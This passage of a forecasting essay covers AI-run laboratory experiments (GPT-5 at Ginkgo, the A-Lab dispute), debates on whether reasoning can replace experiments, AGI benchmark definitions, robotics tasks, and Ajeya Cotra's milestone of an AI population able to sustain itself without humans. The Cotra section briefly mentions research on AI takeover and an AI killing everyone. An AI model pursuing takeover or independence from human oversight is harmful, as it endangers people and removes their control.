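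The project took six rounds over six months, and the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best one made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe ($698), and produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates of samples that GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws.

People mainly prepared supplies and loaded and unloaded the machines, but they also gave more important help. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the instruments. They changed some of the stock solutions when GPT-5 noted that repeated measurements disagreed, and later bought ingredients it had suggested. Before the fourth round, they improved the cell extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access, more data, analysis tools and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat. Results improved sharply in that round, but nobody can tell how much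 each change contributed.

The paper's figures also show that GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the saving. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. Ginkgo's workflow used a smaller, fixed amount of both, and GPT-5 varied only the other ingredients. A litre of the cheapest mixture cost about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the earlier recipe, and roughly four-fifths of that difference came from using less extract and DNA. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that produced more protein with less of these expensive ingredients, but the better extract may have helped with that too.

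Before GPT-5 had access to the record paper, it suggested several ingredients that were important to that paper's success, which is some evidence of scientific judgement. It might have drawn them from other published work, but it had to identify them as potentially useful for this problem. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a summary of an interview with Ginkgo's Jason Kelly, the system beat the record by running experiments around the clock and sharing data across a hundred parallel hypotheses, rather than by being smarter than scientists.

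The experiment can't show how much GPT-5's intelligence mattered, because Smith and colleagues compared its mixtures with a published recipe. They would also have needed a comparison with human scientists, or an ordinary optimisation program, using the same robots and improved ingredients. The improvement was also fairly specific to the original protein. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six appeared clearly on a standard test, though a more sensitive test detected nine.

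GPT-5 worked at the fourth level. It also did much of what the fifth level requires, because it chose its own experiments within limits people set. Smith and colleagues expect this kind of work to become common across biology, medicine and some of chemistry.

### The A-Lab dispute

In November 2023, a team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, working with Google DeepMind, reported that its autonomous laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. According to Chemistry World, the laboratory performed 21 experiments a day and succeeded with 71% of the 58 compounds it attempted. The materials scientist Basita Das told Helix (2026), a Northwestern University science magazine, that a chemist might produce one or two materials in five years.

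A-Lab automated the whole cycle, from proposing a recipe to revising it after a failure, at least for one kind of experiment. The team chose compounds that were stable according to computer predictions but weren't listed in a standard database as having been made. Software proposed recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders and X-rayed the products. A-Lab's own software then made the first judgment of whether the compound had formed, by comparing the X-ray pattern with the expected one, and changed the recipe if it hadn't.

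Four months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the 43 products in the published data, including some that had needed human intervention. They praised the robots and the recipe planning but concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought A-Lab had misidentified most of the products and had correctly identified the rest, which other researchers had already reported.

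The most common problem was disorder, in which two kinds of metal atom occupy the same positions in a crystal at random instead of alternating in a regular pattern. The computer predictions assumed a regular pattern, and many of the compounds would have been new if they had one. But chemists often already knew the random version, and the two can be hard to tell apart with X-rays if the atoms have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. A-Lab's team chose its targets from a database that contained no disordered compounds, so a known material could look new.

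They also objected to how A-Lab tested for success. A program that only checks whether a pattern fits the intended compound will sometimes find a fit when the sample contains something else. Before claiming a new material, a chemist should rule out leftover ingredients, contamination, and known materials that the same ingredients could have formed.

According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Ceder replied that a person could analyse the samples better than A-Lab had, and that the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. In *Author Correction*, a correction to the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) acknowledged the concerns about the compounds' novelty and identification. According to Briefly's summary of the correction, also titled *Author Correction*, "new" now means new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The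 summary also reports that the team reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and that peer reviewers checked this work. The team confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive.

The two groups still appear to disagree about how many compounds A-Lab identified correctly. But A-Lab's team no longer claims that the laboratory had discovered dozens of materials unknown to science, which was the claim that attracted attention.

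A forecaster who asks about AI discoveries should have independent specialists judge them. The judges would need a definition of "new" fixed in advance, a search of the literature up to the day of the claim, and enough data to test ordinary explanations. Judging can be slow; A-Lab ran for 17 days, but its team corrected the paper more than two years later. Questions about cost or binding are easier to judge because a second laboratory can repeat the measurement without knowing everything chemists have ever made.

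### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Long before these projects, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would need surprisingly little data. In his short story "That Alien Message" (2008), an unusually clever humanity receives pictures from another universe, encoded in flickering stars. People have ten years to study each picture before the next arrives, and after three they understand much of the other universe's physics. They later read the aliens' physics papers and learn far more from the experiments in them than the aliens did.

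The humans in the story stand for an AI that thinks much faster and better than its makers. Yudkowsky's most famous claim in the story is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

Yudkowsky's argument rests on how much an observation can reveal. One bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. To pick out one of a billion equally likely hypotheses, an ideal reasoner needs about 30 bits. Someone who rules out only a quarter with each bit needs about 72. A webcam frame contains millions of bits, many of them redundant, so the theoretical limit would allow an AI to learn much more than people do from the same data. Yudkowsky thinks even Einstein was far from this limit.

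Yudkowsky himself mentions the weak point, which is that data can't reveal anything about a quantity they don't correlate with. One reader of the story added that an AI could presumably learn nothing about human psychology from a video of a falling rock, however many bits the video contained.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, an essay by titotal, discusses a similar problem with the apple. For an apple falling near the Earth, the predictions of Einstein and Newton differ by roughly one part in a billion. Over a fall of five metres, that is a few nanometres, far too little for a webcam to detect. An AI might still think of general relativity, which is all that Yudkowsky claims, but it would need other evidence to find out whether the theory was true. The same difficulty arises in developing a drug or a battery, where thinking of the right design is only useful if the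 AI can tell it apart from the wrong ones.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the economic idea of marginal returns to ask how much extra intelligence would help with different kinds of work. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from a cleverer scientist.

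Amodei lists five things that limit the returns to intelligence. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Data may also be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists lack the measurements to choose between their many ideas. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a superintelligence could predict them only slightly further ahead than is possible today. People impose limits through laws, clinical trials and their own habits. Finally, nobody can break the laws of physics.

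He nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

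CRISPR is a good example of knowledge that existed before anyone put it to use, and it supports both Yudkowsky's case and Amodei's. But hindsight makes its usefulness look easier to spot than it was. In the 1980s CRISPR was one of many puzzling features of bacteria, and a clever AI might have had to investigate many others that led nowhere.

The two men differ most about how short the wait could become. Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, even though the latter wouldn't require a higher average speed. He thinks laboratories could work on many discoveries at once, but each discovery would still need an "irreducible" number of attempts, and each attempt takes time. More laboratories could therefore produce more discoveries without making any single one arrive much sooner.

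Amodei thinks an AI might reduce some delays, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces a slower one on animals, or by designing better instruments. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how far such improvements can go and how long they take, so laboratory data could help settle it.

### What each side should expect to see

A project with *n* successive rounds of experiments, each lasting *d* days, takes at least *n* × *d* days, however fast anyone thinks between rounds. Twelve two-week rounds take 24 weeks. An AI could shorten the project to six weeks by learning enough from each round to need only three, or to twelve weeks by running all twelve rounds but halving the length of each. Testing ten times as many samples in every round saves time only if the extra results make a later round unnecessary.

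The calculation for nanotechnology used an assumed share of work that AI couldn't speed up, but researchers in a working laboratory can count and time the rounds of experiments. Three views lead to different expectations as AI improves. Amodei describes the third, an extreme position, and rejects it.

| Measurement | Thinking mostly replaces experiments (Yudkowsky) | Thinking helps up to a limit (Amodei) | Experiments set the pace |
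|---|---|---|---|
| Successive rounds per discovery | Fall to a very small number | Fall, then level off | Stay about the same |
| Designs that work at the first attempt | Nearly all | More, but with large differences between fields | Few more than now |
| Discoveries made from existing data | Very common | Fairly common, especially overlooked tools | Rare |

The table omits the total number of experiments because it would not be very informative. An AI that needed fewer experiments per discovery could still run more experiments than ever if it pursued many more discoveries.

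Yudkowsky and Amodei both expect a moderate fall in the number of rounds, so seeing one would count only against the third view. To tell their views apart, forecasters would have to see whether the number kept falling as AI became much more capable than people, or stopped at some minimum.

The results so far don't show that experiments are becoming unnecessary. GPT-6.2 needed more tests per successful protein than a specialised program did, and GPT-5 had 36,000 mixtures to learn from. But neither result is strong evidence of a permanent limit. Both were general-purpose models, one of them released in 2025, and neither project was designed to find out how few experiments a model could need.

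### Which laboratory tasks would test this

The clearest test of the AI's contribution would hold the equipment constant. Ginkgo, for example, could give the same robots, ingredients and number of samples to a new AI model, an older one, a team of experts and an ordinary optimisation program. All four would have the same target, on a problem with no published answer. If the new model reached the target in two rounds and the others needed six, the difference could hardly be due to the robots.

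Protein design would allow a similar test with a single round. Every year, developers could submit the same number of designs for a fresh set of targets, and one independent laboratory could test them all. If the success rate rose from 11% to 50%, each success would take an average of two tests instead of nine. The judge would need to keep the targets secret until each test and choose sets of similar difficulty. Developers would also have to filter their designs with the same specialised software, or none at all, because the results might otherwise reflect differences in the filters.

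An AI could also record its predictions for 100 planned experiments. If 95 were correct, most of the experiments would have been unnecessary, at least for an AI that knew which of its predictions to trust. Specialists would have to disagree about the likely results, since anyone can predict that salt will dissolve in water. This is probably the cheapest test of Yudkowsky's view, because laboratories already plan to run thousands of experiments.

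Many of the figures in announcements measure equipment or budgets instead. They include samples per day, hours without human help, data points collected and candidate materials listed. These figures still matter to forecasters because cheaper experiments can speed up research even if the AI is no cleverer. Sequoia Capital reports that Ginkgo is trying to go from spending 95% of a research budget on overheads to spending 90% on the chemicals for experiments, which would produce ten times as much data per dollar. But a company could achieve this with a mediocre AI and excellent robots. The cost of a gram of protein reflects both the AI and the equipment, so interpreting it requires a comparison like the one above.

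Developers also tend to choose experiments that are quick and easy to measure. Ginkgo's reactions usually took 20 hours, while testing whether a drug slows ageing might take years. A forecaster who looked only at fast experiments would miss most of the delay Amodei has in mind. At least one test should involve slow work, such as finding a one-week measurement that predicts the result of a one-year study. The judges would have to wait a year to check the prediction, but other researchers could use the shorter measurement from then on.

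One possible forecast question is whether, within a year of the arrival of TED-AI, an AI will solve an unpublished laboratory problem in at most a third of the rounds that an expert team needs with the same equipment. As an illustration, someone who expects rapid physical change might say 80%, and someone who thinks experiments limit the pace might say 10%. Success would then multiply the odds on the first view by eight, and failure would cut them by more than three-quarters. For a forecaster who starts at even odds, the expected information is 0.40 bits, about twice that of the intermediate feat in the earlier example. Either result would be consistent with Amodei's view, depending on whether the minimum number of rounds needed to solve the problem was more than a third of the number the experts needed.

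## Assembly, household and engineering tasks

In a laboratory, an AI can leave awkward manual work to a technician or purpose-built equipment. Other proposed tasks require a robot to do the manual work itself, such as assembling a model car, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or wiring a house. People often quote forecasts about these tasks as forecasts about AGI.

### The model Ferrari

The most widely quoted example is the Metaculus question about the first general AI system. To count, a single software system has to meet four conditions:

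1. It passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try hard to tell it from a person.
2. Given suitable motors and grippers, and instructions written for people, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car from 1979, or the equivalent.
3. It answers at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice exams, and 90% on average.
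4. It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with one attempt at each.

In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was February 2033, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from March 2029 to June 2041.

The chance that a system meets all four conditions by a given year can't be higher than its chance of meeting the hardest one. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 99% chance of passing the exams by 2030, 99% for the programming, 80% for the Turing test and 35% for the model car. The chance of all four is then at most 35%, and it would be 27% if the four were independent. If an AI passed the exams and the programming test tomorrow, the upper limit would still be 35%, so a forecast that people quote as "AGI" can depend almost entirely on how soon robots can do manual assembly.

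Alvin Ånestrand, in *Forecasting AGI* (2025), judged that AI was already close to the exam threshold, since OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 88.7%, and that robotic skill would probably be the last condition met. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, thinks the robotics condition makes the definition too strict, but that the definition is too lax in other ways because none of its conditions involves long projects or new scientific ideas. An AI could be able to do most remote jobs years before it met the definition, or could meet the definition without being able to do those jobs.

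The median forecast has also slipped by about two and a half years, from the middle of 2030 when Ånestrand wrote in February 2025, over the following sixteen months. Yet almost everyone, including superforecasters and AI experts, underestimated AI progress over roughly that period, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. If the forecast date for AGI moves later while AI progresses faster than expected, something other than the AI's intelligence is probably causing the delay, and the robot is an obvious candidate.

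Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, which involves school exams, ambiguous sentences, a video game and a Turing test, but no robot. Its forecasters once expected such a system in January 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. By June 2026 they expected it in June 2028. The Turing test may be the obstacle. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about another group's forecasts, pointed out that judges might still be able to tell an AI from a person long after AI had transformed the economy. An AI gives itself away when it refuses a dangerous request with a short lecture or answers a hard question too well. To pass, it would need a developer who wanted to build a convincing impostor, and both Metaculus questions assume that such a developer will exist.

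The words "or the equivalent" keep the main question answerable if the manufacturer withdraws the kit, but they also require a judge to decide which other kits are as difficult. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on AI forecasts by the blogger Scott Alexander, loosely describes the task as assembling a Lego set. Lego bricks click into place even if the builder is slightly clumsy, while a detailed scale model can have tiny screws, thin tubes and parts that break easily. A judge who accepted a Lego set might resolve the question years earlier than one who didn't.

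The task is also easier than it looks because a single successful demonstration is enough. Suppose the kit takes 500 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct a mistake. It would finish less than one car in a hundred. But if the developer let it try 100 times, there would be a 48% chance of at least one finished car, and the developer could publish the video of that attempt. To finish nine cars out of ten, the robot would need to get 99.98% of the steps right. A factory owner would care about how often the robot finishes a car, and one success is little evidence of that.

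Critics have long complained that forecasters answer the question's title rather than its conditions. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 1,900 forecasters have read the conditions, but the kinds of news that change their forecasts offer some evidence. According to 80,000 Hours, the mean forecast fell from 50 years away to five in about four years, while chatbots improved far more than robots did. Forecasters who expected the model car task to be the last condition met should have changed their forecasts only if they thought the same advances would help robots. That view is reasonable, because many robots now run on models that combine vision, language and movement. The fall is therefore consistent with the complaint but doesn't prove it.

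### Coffee, and a bet without robots

Wozniak's coffee test requires much less dexterity than assembling the Ferrari. But the Ferrari builder works at a bench with all the parts in front of it and every step written down, while the coffee robot has to find the coffee, the machine and a cup in a home that nobody prepared for it, and work out what the buttons do.

How hard it is for a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen depends on the equipment there. With a capsule machine, the robot only has to insert a capsule and press a button, but with whole beans and a stovetop pot, it has to grind and measure the coffee, fill the pot, screw it together and control the heat. A developer who picked ten homes with capsule machines could truthfully announce a robot that makes coffee in unfamiliar kitchens. A forecaster should therefore have someone other than the developer choose the homes at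 random, or state how many must have each kind of equipment.

In 2022, Marcus extended the coffee test to cooking in a list of five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029. In December 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left his job advising OpenAI on preparing for AGI. The bet covers ten tasks, with a deadline at the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. None of the ten involves cooking or requires a robot.

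Brundage wins if a panel decides that AI can do eight of the ten tasks. For a question about general ability, this rule is better than Metaculus's because the date depends on the eighth task AI masters, so one unusually hard task can't decide the result. But three of the tasks are to produce a book of Pulitzer Prize quality, a screenplay of Oscar quality and a scientific discovery of Nobel Prize quality. AI can miss only two of the ten, so it must do at least one of these three for Brundage to win. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so the bet is good only for someone at least 91% sure of winning.

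Like other cognitive milestones, a win for Brundage would reveal little about how soon new factories would follow.

### What AI researchers expected

The largest source of forecasts about manual tasks is a series of surveys of AI researchers, conducted in 2016, 2022 and 2023 by a team led by Katja Grace. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the exact wording of each task. Four of them need a robot:

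- Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop.
- Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, using robot hardware that isn't specialised for the job.
- Beat the fastest human runners in a five-kilometre race through city streets, using a two-legged robot body.
- Install the electrical wiring in a new home, given a one-sentence request and the information an electrician would get.

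Respondents estimated when each task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories would need less than a year to get AI to do the task, if it chose to. They were told to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. This definition keeps commercial interest out of the forecast but makes the forecast hard to check. If no robot has wired a house by 2040, the task may still be feasible, because well-funded laboratories may not have been interested in it.

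Alexander reports that the median date for laundry was mid-2021 among the 2016 respondents and 2027 among the 2022 respondents. The date moved back by almost as many years as had passed, so laundry was still about five years away. He suspects that people often choose a delay that sounds suitable for a hard but solvable problem, and give the same delay whenever they are asked. The date for Lego moved much less, from 2026 to 2027. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, which gave early 2026 for laundry and dates between about 2027 and 2029 for Lego and IKEA furniture, depending on the calculation. It also puts the 2016 respondents' date for laundry at early 2024 rather than mid-2021, apparently because the average was calculated differently.

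In 2023, the AI researchers surveyed gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. House wiring was one of the six exceptions, but they still expected AI to wire a house before it could carry out a machine-learning study and write it up for a leading conference, or regularly prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. AI has since made far more progress in mathematics than in electrical work. Despite their expertise in AI, the researchers misjudged how the difficulty of manual work compared with that of their own.

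### How wording moves the date

The same surveys contain the clearest evidence of how much wording matters. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation.

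Both questions told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption". If respondents followed that instruction, the 69 years doesn't include the delay between what AI can do and what firms and governments allow it to do, so it isn't evidence of a delay that would support the gradual view of takeoff.

Manual trades don't seem to explain the gap either. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents named a job they expected to be among the last machines could fully take over. The largest group of answers, 91, fell under computing and mathematics, followed by 77 under the sciences. Healthcare, management and the arts came next, so few respondents seem to have been thinking of manual trades.

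80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined a few jobs, such as priest, that people would keep for themselves. Respondents had instructions to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, so they would also have had to forget that instruction. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. They mention that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed, and that only the question about occupations followed several others about particular jobs. Thinking about surgeons and shop assistants one at a time may make full automation seem further off.

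A much smaller change also had a large effect. Some respondents gave the year in which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50%, and others gave the chance by fixed years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. As Alexander argues, most people probably have no settled view on such questions and make up an answer when asked.

One might expect a definition without physical work to produce an earlier date. Published forecasts don't show a consistent pattern.

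| Milestone | Physical work? | Who answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | None | Metaculus, June 2026 | June 2028 |
| Better than people at every cognitive task | None | Open survey by the AI Futures Project | 2030 |
| General AI system | One model car | Metaculus, June 2026 | February 2033 |
| Better than people at every task | All | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Better than leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | None | Expert panel, 2026 | 2050 |
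| Better than people at every occupation | All | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The 2030 figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The 2050 figure comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The survey's milestone is an AI on public sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of those professionals. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. If they do, the experts' median date is 2050, while superforecasters said 2047.

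These experts' milestone included no physical tasks, yet they gave a date 17 years later than Metaculus's forecasters, whose milestone requires an AI to assemble a model car. The word "every" in the experts' milestone may be part of the reason, because an AI that failed at one obscure office job would not meet it. The choice of forecasters probably matters more. The AI Futures Project's respondents and the Institute's experts both forecast when AI would beat people at non-physical work, and their dates were 20 years apart. When two AGI dates differ, it helps to check who gave them before attributing the difference to robotics.

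### Where robots stand

By the end of 2025, robots had done most parts of the household tasks, though not always together. The company Physical Intelligence reported in April that its robots had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. In November it reported robots that made espresso on a professional machine for hours at a time, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home and assembled cardboard boxes in a factory. Wozniak's test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, but different robots had shown these two abilities. Another company, Generalist, showed robot arms copying small Lego structures, a much simpler task than building any set out of the box.

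Whether the survey's laundry task now counts as achieved depends mainly on speed, because the standard is a shop employee. Speed was still a weakness in 2026. *Laborers and Movers*, a Metaculus page on employment, quotes the professional forecaster Ľuboš Saloky, who called humanoid robots experimental and not ready for production because they were slow, expensive and power-hungry, with immature perception and dexterity. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, April 2026) still treated robots that could do most manual tasks as hypothetical when it discussed how quickly factories might make them.

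Developers seem to lack data rather than computing power. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, cites a finding by Epoch AI that developers train the largest models for robotic manipulation with about 1% of the computing power used for leading models in other fields. Language models can learn from a vast store of existing text, but there is no comparable record of what people's hands feel during tasks such as tightening a screw. Coefficient Giving thinks the data shortage could ease quickly as companies put more robots to work and simulations improve.

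A superintelligence might also need much less data. A commenter on the essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* pointed out that people can learn a new physical skill, such as operating an unfamiliar machine, in tens of hours because they already know a lot about moving through the world. The commenter saw no reason why an AI couldn't transfer skills in the same way. This is a good argument that practice alone won't take decades, but it doesn't apply to hardware limits, such as a gripper too weak to turn a screw.

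Forecasters can tell whether the hardware or the AI caused a failure by letting a person operate the robot. If a skilled operator can build the model Ferrari using the robot's cameras and grippers and the AI can't, the hardware is good enough and the AI caused the failure. If the operator fails too, the AI's failure isn't evidence about its intelligence. The operator would need time to practise, and the comparison might be slightly unfair to them because they have to work with a delay and no sense of touch.

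This distinction matters for takeoff because the two problems would take different amounts of time to solve. If the AI is the only obstacle, an intelligence explosion could turn existing robots into competent electricians almost overnight through a software update. If the hands are an obstacle, someone has to design better ones, test how quickly they wear out and build factories to make them. A useful question would be whether, within six months of TED-AI's arrival, an AI could assemble an unfamiliar kit using a robot that was already on sale before then. People who expect rapid physical change should mostly say yes, while those who think robots must learn by slow practice in the real world should mostly say no.

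Gradualists would learn more from prices. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030. Households and small firms might buy a robot at that price. But a manufacturer could get the price below $20,000 by finding a cheaper motor or selling at a loss, without any advance in AI.

### Designing an engine or a chip

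An AI can design a new engine, chip or material and leave people to make it, so a forecaster can use such a task as a test of superintelligence without waiting for better robots. But it is hard to decide how much of the engineering the AI did.

In June 2024, LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, test-fired a small rocket engine that its software had designed. The engine burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, produced about 5 kilonewtons of thrust (enough to lift half a tonne) and worked at the first attempt. LEAP 71 said that nobody had intervened in the design and that going from the specification to manufacturing had taken less than two weeks. The test provided measured results from a real engine, which is stronger evidence than most announcements include. The software could work this quickly because engineers had already done much of the thinking, writing their own knowledge into it as rules and physical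 models rather than relying on a neural network to teach itself rocketry.

Google's case concerns a smaller part of the work. In 2021, its researchers reported that a program trained by trial and error could arrange the main blocks of a computer chip in under six hours, at least as well as human experts who needed months. People still decided what the chip should do and designed the blocks. Google used the method for its own AI chips. Critics, including a team at the University of California, San Diego, then tested the method and found that older software often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the critics hadn't first trained the program on other chips and had given it far less computing power. Both sides agreed that the layouts worked, so a working chip couldn't resolve their disagreement about whether the AI deserved the credit.

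"Novel" is a poor condition for such a task, because any engineer can make an engine that nobody has built before by changing the length of a pipe. A-Lab's team had trouble with the same word when describing crystals. A performance target is easier to judge. For example, the engine might have to produce 10% more thrust per kilogram than any engine of its type at the time of the forecast, using the same fuel, and run for ten minutes on an independent test stand. An engine that did this would differ from earlier ones in a way that matters, and no one would have to decide whether the idea behind it was new.

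To measure how much the humans contributed, the judge could forbid changes to the brief once the AI has received it. From then on, people may manufacture parts, run tests and report the results, but they may not alter the design or suggest changes, and they must log their hours. A second team gets the same brief, budget and ordinary engineering software, but no AI. If the second team reaches the target just as quickly, the AI contributed little, even if it produced every drawing for the first team. This comparison would be expensive for a rocket engine but much less so for a pump, a heat exchanger or a small electric motor, and the result would be nearly as informative about AI.

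Engineering tasks are better evidence about takeoff than most household tasks, if forecasters measure the right period. Suppose an engine normally takes 12 months to design and 18 months to build, test and correct. An AI that finishes the design in two weeks makes that stage 24 times as fast, but shortens the whole project only from 30 months to 18 and a half, a saving of 38%. Designing the engine in one second would save only another two weeks. Forecasters should therefore measure the time from when the AI receives the brief to when there is a working engine.

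## AI that can sustain itself without humans

An AI that can design an engine still needs people to mine the metal, build the engine and keep the power on. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has proposed a task that AI would have to do without any such help. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she described a self-sufficient AI population, made up of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them. It could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. She thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

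Cotra wanted a milestone that people couldn't water down as they had "AGI". She told 80,000 Hours about a conference panel whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven of the ten panellists expected it by 2030, but eight also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked some of them how both could be true, they backed away from the definition and said that AGI had more or less arrived already. Nobody could easily claim that self-sufficient AI had already arrived. The milestone also matters to her research on whether AI could take over the world, because an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would be destroying itself too.

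### What the AI would have to do

The definition is short, but Cotra lists a great deal of work behind it:

1. The AI must keep its existing hardware going. It has to repair, and eventually replace, the chips, the buildings around them and the power supply. With hardware like today's, this would take large numbers of robots.
2. It must make more copies of itself. At first it could make its programs smaller or more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but those savings would run out.
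3. It must then make more hardware. It has to mine high-purity quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct new buildings and power stations.
4. It must keep growing when its supplies run short. This means finding new materials and sources of energy, coping with the heat and pollution from its own industry, and preparing for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to require science far beyond what people know now.

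"Indefinitely" therefore means until the AI reaches hard physical limits. An observer in 2036 might be able to tell whether AI could repair a power station or make chips, but would have to guess whether it would make the discoveries it needed a century later. A forecaster who wanted a checkable version could replace "indefinitely" with a fixed amount of growth, such as doubling the number of chips.

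Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had already suggested a similar definition of AGI. Coinlive reported that he meant AI powerful enough to carry on civilisation by itself if it had robot bodies and all humans disappeared. He admitted that this would be very hard to measure. Buterin assumes the AI has robot bodies, whereas Cotra asks whether enough robots would already be in place.

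### Why Cotra includes deployment

An AI that could run the whole supply chain wouldn't meet Cotra's definition if people had never let it do so. If people still built and repaired the power stations and then all died, the AI might not be able to build the robots it needed before the power failed.

Cotra calls this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers to race to automate as soon as AI can do the work, because it would make them faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. If someone expects a much longer delay, she wants the forecast to reveal that real disagreement about the future.

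Cotra is probably right about the AI companies. They face little regulation and like new technology, and METR's report on Anthropic suggests that they start using AI quickly. But a self-sufficient AI population also needs mines and power grids, which governments regulate much more closely. Cotra replies that AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers. That would help where managers are reluctant to use AI, but a company that buys a mine still needs permission to run it.

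In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's argument that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Developers have to wait for a system to fail in real conditions before it can learn from the failures, and people may not want it tested on them. This reluctance should matter less for a chip factory than for self-driving cars, because a factory has no passengers to endanger. But the factory's owner may still not want a robot to learn by breaking an expensive machine.

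A "no" could also mean only that the robots were in the wrong places. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar milestone that reduces this problem by allowing a brief period, with no further AI progress, for adapting existing robots and factories to new work.

Nobody can fully test whether AI could sustain itself without humans while people are still alive. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and no one is sure how replaceable the remaining workers are. Owners could at least test individual sites, for example by keeping all staff out of a power station for three months, except in an emergency, and seeing whether it kept generating electricity. Even if every site passed, the whole system might still fail without people, because each site could have relied on spare parts from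 factories that still employed them.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) proposed a scale for measuring how close a whole sector is to running without people. She warned that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

The scale depends on how much output would change if people stopped working in the sector. Farm output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000, because tractors and combine harvesters can't run a farm by themselves. Taking away the machines instead would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines each make the other more productive.

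Cotra defines three points on the scale:

- AI reaches adequacy when machines can produce something without people, however little.
- It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing all the people would.
- It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left.

AI has already reached supremacy in chess. Someone who wanted to win the most games per dollar would use computers alone, because a human partner would add cost and could at best agree with every move.

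In an invented example, a chip factory with a fixed budget makes 100 silicon wafers a day with its staff and the AI of 2020.

| Stage | People and current AI | AI alone | Change if people leave | Change if the factory goes back to 2020 AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
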